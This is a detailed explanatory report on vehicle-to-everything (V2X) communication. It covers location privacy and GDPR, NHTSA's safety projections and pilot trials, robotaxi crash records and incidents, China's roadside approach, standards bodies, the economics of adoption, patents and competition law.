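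Tests with real equipment also suggest that tracking is practical. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) reports an experiment by Jonathan Petit and colleagues in which tracking succeeded 40% of the time with two listening stations and 90% with eight.

One countermeasure is a mix zone, an area where vehicles encrypt their messages while they change pseudonyms. In simulations in *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020), eavesdroppers still linked 68% of pseudonyms across such zones when some vehicles did not cooperate. Adding decoy messages from vehicles that do not exist greatly reduced tracking, but genuine receivers then need a reliable way to ignore the decoys. Broadcasting vehicle size in coarser steps would also help privacy, but collision warnings would then rely on a less accurate outline of the vehicle.

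Number-plate cameras can already track cars, and mobile operators can locate phones. V2X adds a cheap tracking method that needs neither a clear view nor access to an operator's records. In *Report on connected vehicle de-anonymisation research review and impact study*, written for European road authorities, Maerivoet and Ons (2025) found that V2X data could reveal people's homes, workplaces and daily schedules. They warned that private companies with moderate resources could cause serious harm, and that no single technique gives complete protection.

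### What European law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), location data are personal data if they identify a person directly or indirectly, even if a pseudonym replaces the person's name. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the group of national data protection authorities, concluded that C-ITS messages are personal data.

The European Union's amended directive allows such data to be processed only as far as its listed services need them for road safety or security and for managing traffic, mobility or incidents. Operators must use anonymous data where this is feasible and serves the purpose. Otherwise, they must use pseudonymous data if that is feasible and serves the purpose. A traffic count can be anonymous, but an awareness message has to remain linkable for at least a few seconds so that the receiver can tell whether two positions belong to the same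 car.

The directive leaves the details to later specifications, which must name the categories of personal data and set safeguards, including limits on storage. For C-ITS, these specifications do not exist yet, though the European Commission held a first workshop on their scope in June 2025.

Legal limits matter more for road authorities than for criminals with hidden receivers, who would ignore them. The authorities' units at traffic signals would be in the same places as the simulated eavesdropper in Luxembourg. If the law required these units to delete each awareness message within seconds, unless it records a crash, the signals could still respond to approaching traffic.

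## What the evidence says about safety and whether self-driving vehicles need V2X

Signatures and plausibility checks are justified only if the messages they protect prevent crashes. The evidence comes from projections, field trials and crash records. Projections give the largest estimates but rest on assumptions about equipment that hardly any car had. Trials show how real devices and drivers behave, but all were too small to show how many crashes they prevented. Crash records are the most direct evidence, but the best record for automated cars comes from a fleet that appears to drive without direct V2X.

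### How the American projection works

In NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), the American road safety agency proposed to require V2V radios in all new light vehicles. It estimated that 30 years later the radios would prevent 424,901 to 594,569 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives a year. (NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023, in a notice also titled *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications*.)

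The calculation in NHTSA (2017) multiplies three numbers for each year:

benefit = P × E × C

P is the number of crashes or deaths the technology could address, E is the share that a warning would prevent, and C is the share of crashes in which the vehicles have the right equipment.

To find P, NHTSA started from 5.5 million police-reported crashes and about 33,000 deaths a year. It left out crashes with only one vehicle or with four or more, and any involving a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle or heavy vehicle. Of the remaining 3.4 million, it counted only those that two warnings address, one for a vehicle crossing at a junction and the other for an oncoming vehicle during a left turn. It also removed crashes in which a driver was drowsy or incapacitated or a vehicle had failed mechanically. This left 1.06 million crashes and 2,372 deaths, about 7% of all road deaths.

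With C at 100%, anyone can reproduce the agency's estimate of lives saved:

| Type of crash | Deaths a year (P) | Share prevented (E) | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 1,824 | 43–56% | 784–1,021 |
| Left turn | 548 | 37–63% | 203–345 |
| Total | 2,372 | | 987–1,366 |

The total is 3 to 4% of road deaths. Advocates of V2X often say, as the proposal does, that V2V could avoid or mitigate 80% of crashes with unimpaired drivers. The research behind that figure counted crashes in which a message might be relevant, which is closer to P than to the final benefit.

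C depends on how quickly cars get the equipment. Let r be the share of cars with a radio and a the share that also have the warning software. A crossing crash counts if both cars have radios and at least one has the software, so C = 2ar − a². In a left-turn crash, only the turning car's software matters, so C = ar. For 2030, NHTSA assumed r = 55.8% and a = 33.7%, so C is 26% for crossing crashes and 19% for left-turn crashes. With these values, the estimate of lives saved falls to between 244 and 332.

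| Year | Cars with a radio | Cars with warning software | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 5% | 23–31 |
| 2030 | 56% | 34% | 244–332 |
| 2040 | 91% | 81% | 789–1,087 |
| 2050 | 99% | 97% | 955–1,321 |

This schedule assumed that the law would require a radio in every new car from 2023, and that carmakers would voluntarily add the software to all of them by 2028. If instead 1% of cars had both, the same formula would give one life saved every seven to ten years.

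The values for E are the weakest part. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016) explains that no cars with V2V were in production, so the agency could not compare crash rates with and without it. NHTSA used a computer model and a driving simulator instead. In the simulator test of the crossing warning, 144 people drove toward a junction where a large truck hid another car approaching at 45 mph (72 km/h). Unless the driver reacted, the cars would collide in 3.3 seconds. Only half of the drivers received a warning. Another 96 people tested the left-turn warning in the same way. NHTSA also checked the model against 50 real crashes with data recorders in both cars and reported a good match.

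That check supports the model's description of how crashes unfold. It cannot show how people react to a warning after two years of false alarms, because volunteers in a simulator expect something to happen. The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out the benefits of roadside units, warnings to pedestrians and other uses of the radio. NHTSA put the cost at $135 to $301 per new vehicle and expected cumulative benefits to exceed cumulative costs between 2029 and 2032.

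All of these benefits come from warning human drivers. An automated car does not look away from the road, so the projection is weak evidence of how much such a car would gain from V2X.

### What the field trials measured

The largest early trial began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in August 2012 and covered 73 lane-miles, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Pilot*. Most of the vehicles could only transmit. A presentation by the U.S. Department of Transportation lists 2,362 transmit-only devices, 289 aftermarket units that could also warn the driver, and 64 cars with built-in systems. The organizers recruited drivers through a hospital and the city's schools, which probably made encounters between equipped cars more common than random recruitment would have.

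In *Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, Nodine, Stevens and colleagues (2015) studied 127 people who drove vehicles with built-in systems for six months each and 293 who drove with aftermarket devices for a year. The systems issued valid alerts in real conflicts, but too often gave false alerts during normal driving. *Independent Evaluation of Heavy Truck Safety Applications*, which covers the trucks in the trial, reached much the same conclusion.

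The evaluation aimed to test the equipment, look for side effects such as distraction, and gather drivers' opinions. It did not try to measure whether the equipment reduced crashes, because the drivers would have had too few. If each of the 127 drivers covered 6,000 miles in six months, they drove about 760,000 miles in total. At four reported crashes per million miles, a typical rate for human drivers in American cities, they would have had about three crashes. Fewer than one of these would have been a crossing or left-turn crash, and the other vehicle would usually have had no radio.

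The computer model behind NHTSA's projection took some of its data on drivers and warnings from the 64 built-in systems in the Ann Arbor trial. The projection and the trial are therefore not independent evidence of the same benefit.

Three more pilots followed in New York, Tampa and Wyoming:

| Pilot | Vehicles | Roadside units | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3,000 city vehicles | 470 | Crash, speed and pedestrian warnings on dense streets |
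| Tampa | About 1,000, mostly commuters' cars | More than 40 | Rush-hour crashes and wrong-way driving |
| Wyoming | About 400 planned, many of them trucks | 75 | Storm, wind and crash warnings on Interstate 80 |

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2024) reports that the New York vehicles had six V2V and six V2I applications, and that about 25 people with impaired vision carried devices that helped them cross at traffic signals. In Tampa, warnings appeared in the rearview mirror.

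The New York pilot equipped 3,000 vehicles, about 0.15% of the roughly 2 million registered in the city. If each drove 10,000 miles a year, the fleet would have about 120 reported crashes annually. If encounters were random, two equipped vehicles would crash into each other about once in five years. City vehicles share depots and routes, so the true rate was probably higher, but still far too low to measure a decline.

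Warnings from roadside units could in principle have affected more of the 120 crashes, but the yearly total would vary by about 11 (√120) through chance alone, nearly as much as the 12 crashes that a 10% improvement would prevent. The pandemic also changed traffic during the pilots.

Privacy protections also limited the evidence from New York's $23.5 million pilot. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2018) reports that New York deleted detailed location data and kept only relative movements and the driver's response to each warning. Researchers could still study whether a driver braked after an alert, but they could no longer easily match the alert to a police report about a crash at the same junction. The protection was reasonable because detailed location data can reveal a person's home and routine.

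European trials have also had to estimate safety effects indirectly. DRIVE C2X, which ended in 2014, recorded how drivers changed their speed after messages about weather, road works and speed limits, then calculated the effect on deaths from those changes.

### Alerts over the mobile network

Network alerts reach more people than direct radio because they can appear in navigation apps that drivers already use. In *Statement of Laura Chace*, Chace (2026) told a US Senate committee about alerts for stationary emergency vehicles and work zones, using HAAS Alert's product as an example. An Illinois study that Chace cites found that digital alerts increased drivers' reaction distance four times more than emergency lights alone did, and that drivers braked harshly less often.

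Chace heads ITS America, an association whose members include suppliers of such technology. The finding is plausible, since an app can warn drivers before they come around a bend, but an earlier reaction does not necessarily prevent a crash. Rahul Sakhare, Darcy Bullock and colleagues at Purdue University reported in 2021 that hard braking on Indiana interstates fell by about 80% when warning trucks stood upstream of traffic queues. The trucks sent digital alerts and displayed large lighted signs, so the study does not show how much each contributed to the reduction.

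Chace also mentions American cities where crashes fell by 33% in a year after the cities installed AI systems that detect conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians. Cities tend to put new equipment at junctions that have just had an unusually bad year, and many of those junctions would have improved anyway. A convincing study would compare them with similar junctions that did not get the equipment.

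### What the robotaxi crash records show

The best independent evidence on self-driving cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities between 2021 and 2024.

Robotaxi companies must report scrapes that a private driver would never mention to the police, so IIHS filtered the reports before comparing crash rates. After it removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, 736 crashes remained across all companies. IIHS judged that an ordinary person would probably have reported only 22% of these. Waymo accounted for 89 of the crashes in that 22%, and 64 of those happened in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. Its driverless rate was 1.28 crashes per million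 miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes. The difference would disappear only if IIHS had wrongly dismissed about 140 driverless Waymo crashes, which seems unlikely. The comparison may even understate the difference, because people often fail to report crashes that they should.

| Comparison with human drivers, per mile | Waymo |
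|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% fewer |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% fewer |
| Phoenix | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer |
| Austin (few miles) | 4% more |

The advantage varied by city and was much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The study also provides little evidence about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one in 50 million miles. The results don't extend to other companies either. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and Electrek notes that Tesla's service started too late to appear in the data.

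IIHS did not study communication. Waymo's public descriptions of its cars list cameras, lidar, radar, microphones and detailed maps, but no direct V2X radio. Such a radio would have received little anyway, because few American vehicles and junctions transmit. The cars do use a mobile connection, through which staff can answer the driving software's queries in uncertain situations. The crash record is therefore good evidence that a car can do without messages from other road users, but not that a fleet can do without a network.

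The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that, in the study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often. Better sensors on a robotaxi do little to help an inattentive driver behind it, but a transmitter might help if the following car had a receiver. V2X could therefore help the people around an automated car more than the car itself.

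### Necessary, useful or dispensable?

The argument that automated cars need V2X goes roughly like this:

1. A car's own sensors cannot see through buildings and trucks.
2. Some crashes begin with a road user whom such an obstacle hides.
3. A car can avoid these crashes only if it learns about the hidden road user by radio.
4. Safe automated driving therefore requires V2X.

The first two steps are sound. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about obstacles and add that hazards may appear too close to the car for it to respond safely. The third step fails because the car can also slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see.

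Supporters of V2X claim that it would help self-driving vehicles, which is weaker than claiming that they need it. NHTSA argued in 2017 that radio and on-board sensors would remain complementary even as sensors improved, and that messages "could significantly augment" automated systems. Chace's testimony promotes both V2X and robotaxis without making either a condition for the other, even though ITS America would have reason to claim more.

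The argument that self-driving vehicles don't need V2X rests mainly on Waymo's record, which also affects projections of how many lives V2X would save. If every car drove itself and automation alone cut fatal crossing and left-turn crashes by 68%, only 32% of those deaths would be left for V2X to prevent. NHTSA's estimate of 955 to 1,321 lives saved a year would fall to about 306 to 423. This is a rough illustration, since nobody knows whether the 68% applies to fatal crashes of these types. But it shows that the benefits of automation and V2X overlap, so adding them together would count some lives twice.

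Crash records are unlikely to show soon whether self-driving vehicles need V2X. If V2X prevented 10% of the crashes that Waymo's cars still have, a trial would need about 1,500 crashes among cars without it to detect the difference reliably (80% power at the usual 5% significance level). Those cars would have to drive almost 1.2 billion miles to have that many crashes, and the cars with V2X would have to drive the same distance. Companies could get an answer sooner by comparing hard braking and near misses, as long as they defined both before the trial.

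### A blind corner at 50 km/h

How much does caution cost? A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs this distance to stop from speed v:

d = 0.5v + v²/12

Suppose a self-driving car traveling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 23 meters to stop: 7 meters before the brakes act and 16 meters while braking. A wall hides a side street, so the car can detect a crossing cyclist only when it is 15 meters from her path. If it approaches at 50 km/h, it will still be going about 35 km/h when it reaches her. To stop within 15 meters, it must approach at no more than 39 km/h.

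The table also gives the highest safe speed for shorter views. The time lost is calculated for a car that slows and speeds up gently, at 2 m/s².

| Distance at which the cyclist becomes visible | Highest safe speed | Time lost at the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 23 m | 50 km/h | None |
| 15 m | 39 km/h | 0.7 s |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 1.6 s |
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 3.2 s |

The delay is small at most corners, which helps explain how robotaxis can be both cautious and commercially usable. It becomes a nuisance on a street with a parked van every 20 meters, because the car would never get back up to speed.

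V2X could let the car keep its speed of 50 km/h only if every road user who might come around that wall were certain to transmit. If someone appears from behind a wall once in 1,000 passes and 95% of people carry a working device, a fleet that passes a million such corners a day would still meet 50 people a day who had sent no signal. The cars could stop for all of them at 39 km/h, but not at 50 km/h.

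When only some road users transmit, messages can therefore add warnings but cannot replace cautious driving. They let the car brake sooner and more gently for people who transmit. A roadside sensor with a full view of the side street could do more because it covers everyone there, but strong proof that the sensor works would be needed before the car could rely on it to drive faster. Closed sites such as mines and container ports are an exception to partial adoption, because the operator can equip every vehicle and worker and keep everyone else out.

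Slowing down protects the people whom the car might hit, but it does much less to protect the car from a driver who runs a red light and hits it from the side. Cars with a green light do not normally slow at every crossing street in case someone ignores the signal, and doing so would badly disrupt traffic. An early warning is most useful in this situation. The best-known robotaxi crash of this kind involved a fire engine.

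### Fire engines and dark signals

In August 2023, a fire engine on an emergency call hit a driverless Cruise taxi at a San Francisco junction. According to Cruise, the taxi had a green light, and buildings hid the fire engine, which was using the oncoming lane to get past a red light. The taxi braked too late to avoid the collision.

A message from the fire engine would probably have helped here. If the engine had been traveling at 50 km/h and the taxi had received its position when it was 100 meters away, the taxi would have had about seven seconds before the engine arrived. Stopping from the same speed takes less than three seconds. Equipping emergency vehicles also avoids most of the adoption problem. A city has only a few hundred fire engines and ambulances and can equip all of them. Each car with a receiver then benefits immediately, even if other cars don't have one.

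Most complaints about robotaxis and emergency services were different. The San Francisco Fire Department logged more than 50 incidents in 2023, including cars that stopped in front of fire engines or drove into emergency scenes. A digital notice that closed the street could have kept some of them away, but it would not have moved a car that had already stopped because its software could not find a safe way out. To move such a car, a firefighter needs a way to order it to leave. V2X could carry that order, but the car's ability to obey it by driving around hoses and people does not depend on V2X.

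On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to a large part of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 that day. In some cases, though, the software sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many arrived at once that the answers were slow.

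Roadside units would have been an unreliable remedy. A unit on a signal pole usually shares the signal's power supply, so without a battery it would have failed along with the lamps. The cars could not have inferred an outage from the missing transmission, because most junctions have no unit. With a battery, the unit could have broadcast that the signal was out of order, but a camera can already detect a dark lamp. The cars lacked the information that the whole district had lost power, which would have made it unnecessary to query each junction separately. Waymo said it would give its cars this information in a software update. A single network message from the power company or the city could supply it to every fleet if they all used the same format.

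The power cut also weakens the claim that robotaxis need no outside help. Their sensors and maps were working, but traffic stopped because the cars relied on remote people reached over a mobile connection. A larger disaster could have disabled that connection too.

### China's road-supported approach

The Chinese government has assigned more of the driving task to equipment outside the car. Under a policy it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration, roadside cameras, lidars and radars detect traffic, and computers beside the road or in a data center send the results to cars. In July 2024 the government named 20 cities and groups of cities for pilots. Baidu, which runs one of the country's largest robotaxi services, demonstrated in 2021 that a car could drive itself using only roadside sensors.

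Besides covering blind corners for people without devices, this approach could allow cheaper sensors on each vehicle, but that saving is hard to realize on ordinary roads. If a city equips 10% of its junctions, a car still has to handle the other 90% without help, so its maker can't leave out the sensors it needs there. Chinese companies seem to have reached the same conclusion. Their robotaxis carry full sets of sensors, and Baidu and WeRide have taken them to the Gulf states, where they can't count on finding the same roadside equipment.

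Neither the authorities nor the companies appear to have compared crash rates publicly on pilot-city streets with and without roadside units. Such a comparison would be more informative than any of the American trials, because the pilot cities have large fleets and the units are already installed.

Roadside sensing makes most sense for a service with fixed boundaries. A robotaxi or bus operator could make working roadside units part of its operational design domain and run only where they exist. Its vehicles might then pass corners monitored by these units at full speed. They would need to detect a unit's failure within a fraction of a second and immediately slow to a speed that is safe with their own sensors alone.

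## How the standards are written and why adoption is slow

An ordinary car depends on equipment that rival carmakers and hundreds of road authorities choose, whereas a robotaxi operator that runs only where roadside units work can buy both ends of the radio link from one supplier. Carmakers and road authorities have agreed on most of the standards for basic services, but few of them have bought much equipment.

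### Who writes what

No single organization writes everything a car needs in order to communicate.

| Organization | Who takes part | Contribution to V2X |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Engineers, mostly from companies | Wi-Fi-based radio, American security format |
| 3GPP | Companies, through seven regional standards bodies | LTE-V2X and NR-V2X |
| SAE | Engineers from industry and government | American messages, profiles and performance requirements |
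| ETSI | Companies, public bodies, research institutes | European messages, congestion control, security |
| CEN and ISO | National standards bodies, European and worldwide | Data from signals and roads, shared definitions |
| CAR 2 CAR | Carmakers and suppliers | Profiles for vehicles, rules for sending warnings |
| 5GAA | Carmakers, telecom companies, chipmakers | Use cases and profiles for C-V2X |
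| C-Roads | Transport ministries and road operators | Profiles for roadside units, cross-border tests |

CAR 2 CAR, 5GAA and C-Roads are not formal standards bodies. Vehicle manufacturers founded CAR 2 CAR in 2002, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Release Overview* (2025). Eight companies set up 5GAA in 2016, and eight transport ministries started C-Roads the same year. *10 years of C-ITS deployment in Europe* (2026) reports that C-Roads now reaches 21 countries.

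A carmaker therefore has to combine documents from several organizations, each with its own revision schedule. ISO (2021) describes the C-ITS release as a way to manage this. A release is a dated collection of standards, profiles and parameter values that work together.

### From a use case to a car that parks itself

Automated valet parking shows how long the route to a product is. The driver gets out at the entrance of a garage, and the garage's computers then steer the car to a space by radio. 5GAA's *A visionary roadmap for advanced driving use cases, connectivity, and technologies* (2024) describes these steps:

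1. In June 2022, 5GAA published a report on the use case that relied on public mobile networks. A 2023 update added private networks and direct communication.
2. 5GAA's members worked on a base standard at ETSI, TS 103 882, which defines how the garage controls the car's motion.
3. An implementation profile then sets the minimum testable requirements for both sides. It fixes the control mode, the settings of each communication layer, and the security and safety measures.
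4. The profile is the basis for a Plugtest, an event at which companies connect their products to those of their competitors.
5. Carmakers put the technology to use in their own factories, where new cars drive themselves off the production line.

A factory is the easiest place to start because one company controls the cars, the building and the people in it. A public garage has to serve many brands and also has pedestrians. 5GAA notes that the safety strategy depends on the setting and affects the messages, so a protocol that works in a factory may need additions for a garage. In 2024, 5GAA expected mass deployment of valet parking in 2026, but according to its annual report for 2025, it was still exploring valet parking.

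5GAA guarantees that a car and a garage will work together only if both follow the same version of the same profile.

### Why a published standard is not enough

C-Roads and CAR 2 CAR published the first release of their harmonized profile in September 2025, almost six years after Volkswagen began selling cars with ITS-G5. Most of the ETSI and CEN standards they based it on predate those sales. Before the release, carmakers and road operators worked from separate profiles. C-Roads' *Infrastructure Roadside ITS-G5 System Profile* took its structure and much of its content from CAR 2 CAR's profile, and describes its purpose as choosing a minimum set of standards and filling "the missing gaps".

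The standards leave gaps, so two products can both comply and still behave differently. ETSI's awareness standard, for example, requires only "acceptable" clock synchronization. A profile can replace that word with a figure and a test. In July 2026, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Vehicle C-ITS station profile* (2026) was still adding test entries for position and timing and correcting references to other standards. According to *Looking proudly back at 2025 and enthusiastically forward to 2026*, the previous release, from December 2025, added support for bicycles and rules for warnings about wrong-way and unresponsive drivers. Cars already on the road follow earlier versions unless their makers update them.

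Starting with ITS-G5 also limited what the harmonized profile could achieve. It makes vehicles and roadside units that use this radio more compatible, but it does not help a carmaker that plans to use C-V2X. It also does little for Finland, which puts particular emphasis on messages over mobile networks, as Majala, Kilpiö and colleagues (2025) explain in a study for the country's transport agency.

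The cellular industry's standards leave gaps too. After 3GPP finished LTE-V2X, 5GAA wrote that there were "still many options" for configuring it, and published its own profiles.

### How much equipment is on the road

| Region | Vehicles | Roadside units | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.5 million | About 3,000 | Böhm, November 2025 |
| Europe | 2.5 million | About 3,000 | Juan Alamo of Toyota, April 2026 |
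| Europe | Over 4,200 in public fleets (private cars not included) | About 5,900 | European Commission, using C-Roads data from January 2026 |
| China | About 4% in 2025 | Over 11,000 | TechInsights, March 2026 |

Alamo's figures, which Traffic Technology Today reported, match those Böhm presented for C-Roads five months earlier in *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe* (2025), so they are probably the same count rather than independent confirmation. The European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026) gives an official figure for roadside units that is almost twice as high, although it also relies on C-Roads data and is only two months newer than Böhm's. Road operators could hardly have installed 2,900 units in two months, so Böhm's figure was presumably out of date or left some units out.

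The Commission also counts 32,700 km of major European roads as covered, including 12,000 km covered only by mobile networks. The other 20,700 km have 3,900 roadside units, or one every 5.3 km. A unit with a range of 500 meters reaches 1 km of road, so a car on these roads is in direct contact with a unit for about a fifth of the distance. This is enough to warn drivers of road works ahead, but not to support a car continuously.

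TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports a penetration of around 4% in China and fewer than 30 mass-production models with C-V2X. The 4% more likely refers to new cars than to all cars on the road, since 4% of China's roughly 350 million cars would be 14 million, which is hard to reconcile with so few models. If so, about a million cars with C-V2X joined the fleet in 2025, and the share on the road is far below 4%.

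### Why nobody wants to go first

Two carmakers of equal size, A and B, each decide whether to fit a radio in their cars. The points below are invented, and only their rough proportions matter. A radio costs the maker 3 points. It brings 1 point even if the rival fits no radio, for example through traffic signals, and 5 more if the rival's cars have the same type. Each maker gains another point if it chooses the radio it has already invested in, which is ITS-G5 for A and C-V2X for B. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

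| | B fits ITS-G5 | B fits C-V2X | B fits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fits ITS-G5** | 4, 3 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **A fits C-V2X** | −2, −2 | 3, 4 | −2, 0 |
| **A fits nothing** | 0, −2 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

An outcome is stable if neither maker can improve its result by changing only its own choice. Both makers fitting the same radio is stable, whichever radio it is, and both prefer this to fitting different ones. But neither maker fitting a radio is also stable, because the first to fit one would drop from 0 to −1.

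Disagreement about which radio to use makes waiting more attractive. If A knows that B will choose ITS-G5 or nothing, A should fit ITS-G5 when the chance q that B follows is above 20%, because A's expected gain, 4q − (1 − q), is then positive. If B is equally likely to pick either radio, the chance that B fits one at all must exceed 40%.

In the table, two makers that had chosen different standards would not stay that way, because either could gain 4 points by switching to the other's standard. In practice, switching means new suppliers, new tests and customers whose cars no longer match the latest models. If these drawbacks outweigh the 4-point gain, the makers will keep using different standards.

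A car with both radios would avoid the dispute. If the second radio takes 1 point off A's score, A gets 3 points whichever radio B chooses. But A loses 2 points instead of 1 if B fits nothing, so A has even less reason to go first.

### Does the model fit what happened?

In the United States, General Motors put DSRC into a Cadillac in 2017. Toyota announced in 2018 that it would fit DSRC to its American cars from 2021, but suspended the plan about a year later, citing the need for more commitment from other carmakers and for government support to protect the spectrum. Ford announced in 2019 that it would fit C-V2X from 2022, but that date passed without a general rollout.

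This is what the model predicts, but doubts about the spectrum rules could explain it equally well, since no company wants to install a radio that may soon be illegal. The period after the FCC chose C-V2X is more informative. By late 2024, more than 50 organizations, including carmakers, had waivers to use it. But 5GAA was still waiting for the first vehicle deployments, so the FCC's choice of a radio had not made it profitable to deploy first.

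China's experience supports the same conclusion. The government chose C-V2X years ago, and 20 cities have full coverage, but few carmakers have followed. TechInsights expects penetration to reach about 25% by 2030 only if the government tightens its requirements. At the congress where Alamo spoke, Ralf Weber of the chipmaker Qualcomm said that nobody would be interested without "a real business case".

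Volkswagen is the main exception. It made ITS-G5 standard in the Golf it launched in 2019, when hardly any other cars in Europe had it. The model can partly explain this if the 5 points are multiplied by the share of all cars with the same radio, including the maker's own. The largest maker then has the best reason to start, because a company with 10% of the market that acts alone gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, while one with 25%, roughly the Volkswagen group's share of European sales, gets −1 + 1.25 = 0.25.

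However, that calculation uses the share of sales, and the benefit depends on the share of all cars on the road. After six years, equipped Volkswagens make up only about 1% of those cars. The company must have been very patient or had another motive. It may have expected the European rules of 2019, which favored ITS-G5, to lead its rivals to adopt the standard too.

Other carmakers did not follow Volkswagen in adopting ITS-G5. According to 5GAA, the major European carmakers instead signed a joint letter supporting 5G-V2X. With only 1% of cars on ITS-G5, adopting it offered little benefit, and a newer radio gave them a reason to wait. 5GAA is now considering a "dual-technology" plan for Europe that would put the two systems on adjacent channels. This would reduce interference, but Europe would still have two standards.

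A carmaker would gain by going first if an outside reward for fitting a radio were worth more than 1 extra point. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, drafted a protocol in 2024 that gives credit for exchanging hazard warnings. But a carmaker can earn the credit with ITS-G5, C-V2X or a mobile connection to a server, so the protocol rewards communication without getting rival carmakers to use the same direct radio.

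### Patents that nobody can avoid

A patent is standard-essential if nobody can build a compliant product without using the invention. The patent's value rises once a committee has chosen that invention for the standard. Suppose two coding methods work equally well. Before the choice, the owner of one can charge very little, because the committee could pick the other. Once ten million cars use the method and replacing it would cost $30 per car, the owner could demand nearly $30 per car.

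Standards bodies therefore ask participants to promise licenses on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise does not set a price, so disputes end up in court. In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice set out how the two sides must negotiate. The patent holder must notify the user and, if the user is willing to take a license, make a specific written offer. The user must respond promptly and, if it refuses the offer, make a counteroffer. A patent holder that has made a FRAND promise and skips its steps risks breaking competition law if it asks for a sales ban.

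The best-known patent dispute in the car industry concerned mobile connections, not direct V2X. Nokia sued Daimler in Germany in 2019. Daimler wanted its suppliers to take the licenses, which would have tied the royalty to the price of a communication module instead of a whole car. A Mannheim court granted Nokia a sales ban in 2020, but Nokia did not enforce it, and the companies settled in 2021. Many carmakers now pay a flat fee per car to Avanci, which licenses the patents of many holders together. Its 5G license launched in 2023 at a standard rate of $32.

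For a carmaker considering V2X, uncertainty about which patents it must license may matter more than the licence fee. Patent holders can declare their patents to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, but its *Vehicle C-ITS station profile* (2025) states that the consortium has not investigated whether the declared patents are essential and cannot rule out other essential patents. The consortium updated its patent policy in April 2025 because of the growing number of vehicles. The European Commission proposed a public patent register with independent checks in 2023, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

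### What rivals may agree on

Competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices or dividing up customers, but it allows technical standards because they let more companies compete. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to use the standard, and everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

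A 2021 case shows the limit of such cooperation. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on diesel exhaust cleaning. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had assured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission did not object to their work on a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

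Carmakers can therefore agree, for instance, that a V2X position must be accurate to at least 1.5 meters, but not that nobody will offer better accuracy. They can agree on a message format but not on the price of the option. Agreements about launch dates are harder to judge. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *General Documents* include a 2012 memorandum on a joint deployment strategy, and a shared aim like this helps with the coordination problem, but a promise not to launch before rivals would resemble the exhaust case.

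Buyers of patent licenses may also cooperate within limits. In 2024 the German competition authority raised no objection to a plan by BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Thyssenkrupp to negotiate licenses as a group.

### Who is missing from the committees

Standards committees may be open to anyone, but taking part means paying to attend meetings for years. Direct EU grants to the European standards organizations for intelligent transport came to only €1.4 million between 2018 and 2025, the European Commission reports, so most experts attend at their employers' expense. Companies that will sell the equipment can justify this cost more easily than pedestrians can.

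5GAA, an example of this imbalance, had 117 members in 2025: 52 in Europe, 30 in the Americas and 35 in the Asia-Pacific region. Only 7% were nonprofits. Its 18 board seats are reserved for two membership classes that make up 23% of members. A trade association is entitled to set such rules, but its proposals then go to formal standards bodies where similar companies have strong influence. In ETSI, for example, a company's voting weight rises with its turnover.

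Cyclists have some representation through industry. CAR 2 CAR works with makers of electric bicycles and has published a white paper on protecting riders. But manufacturers and riders can disagree, for example on whether a bicycle should broadcast its position by default. Pedestrians have no manufacturers to represent them. European law requires standards bodies to encourage consumer groups to take part. ANEC, which represents consumers, can comment on drafts but cannot vote.

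The absence of cyclists' delegates can affect technical details. Under ETSI's rules for collective perception, a car that swerves triggers an early report, but a cyclist who swerves does not. There may be a good reason, such as saving radio airtime, but a cyclists' delegate would have asked what it was.

Cities own many of the traffic signals that would need roadside units, but national ministries chair C-Roads. Poorer countries have even less say in the decisions, as the seven bodies behind 3GPP come from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Many African countries import used cars with radios already installed. Japan's existing system operates at 760 MHz and Europe's at 5.9 GHz, so a country that imports from both could end up with two incompatible fleets without having chosen either system.

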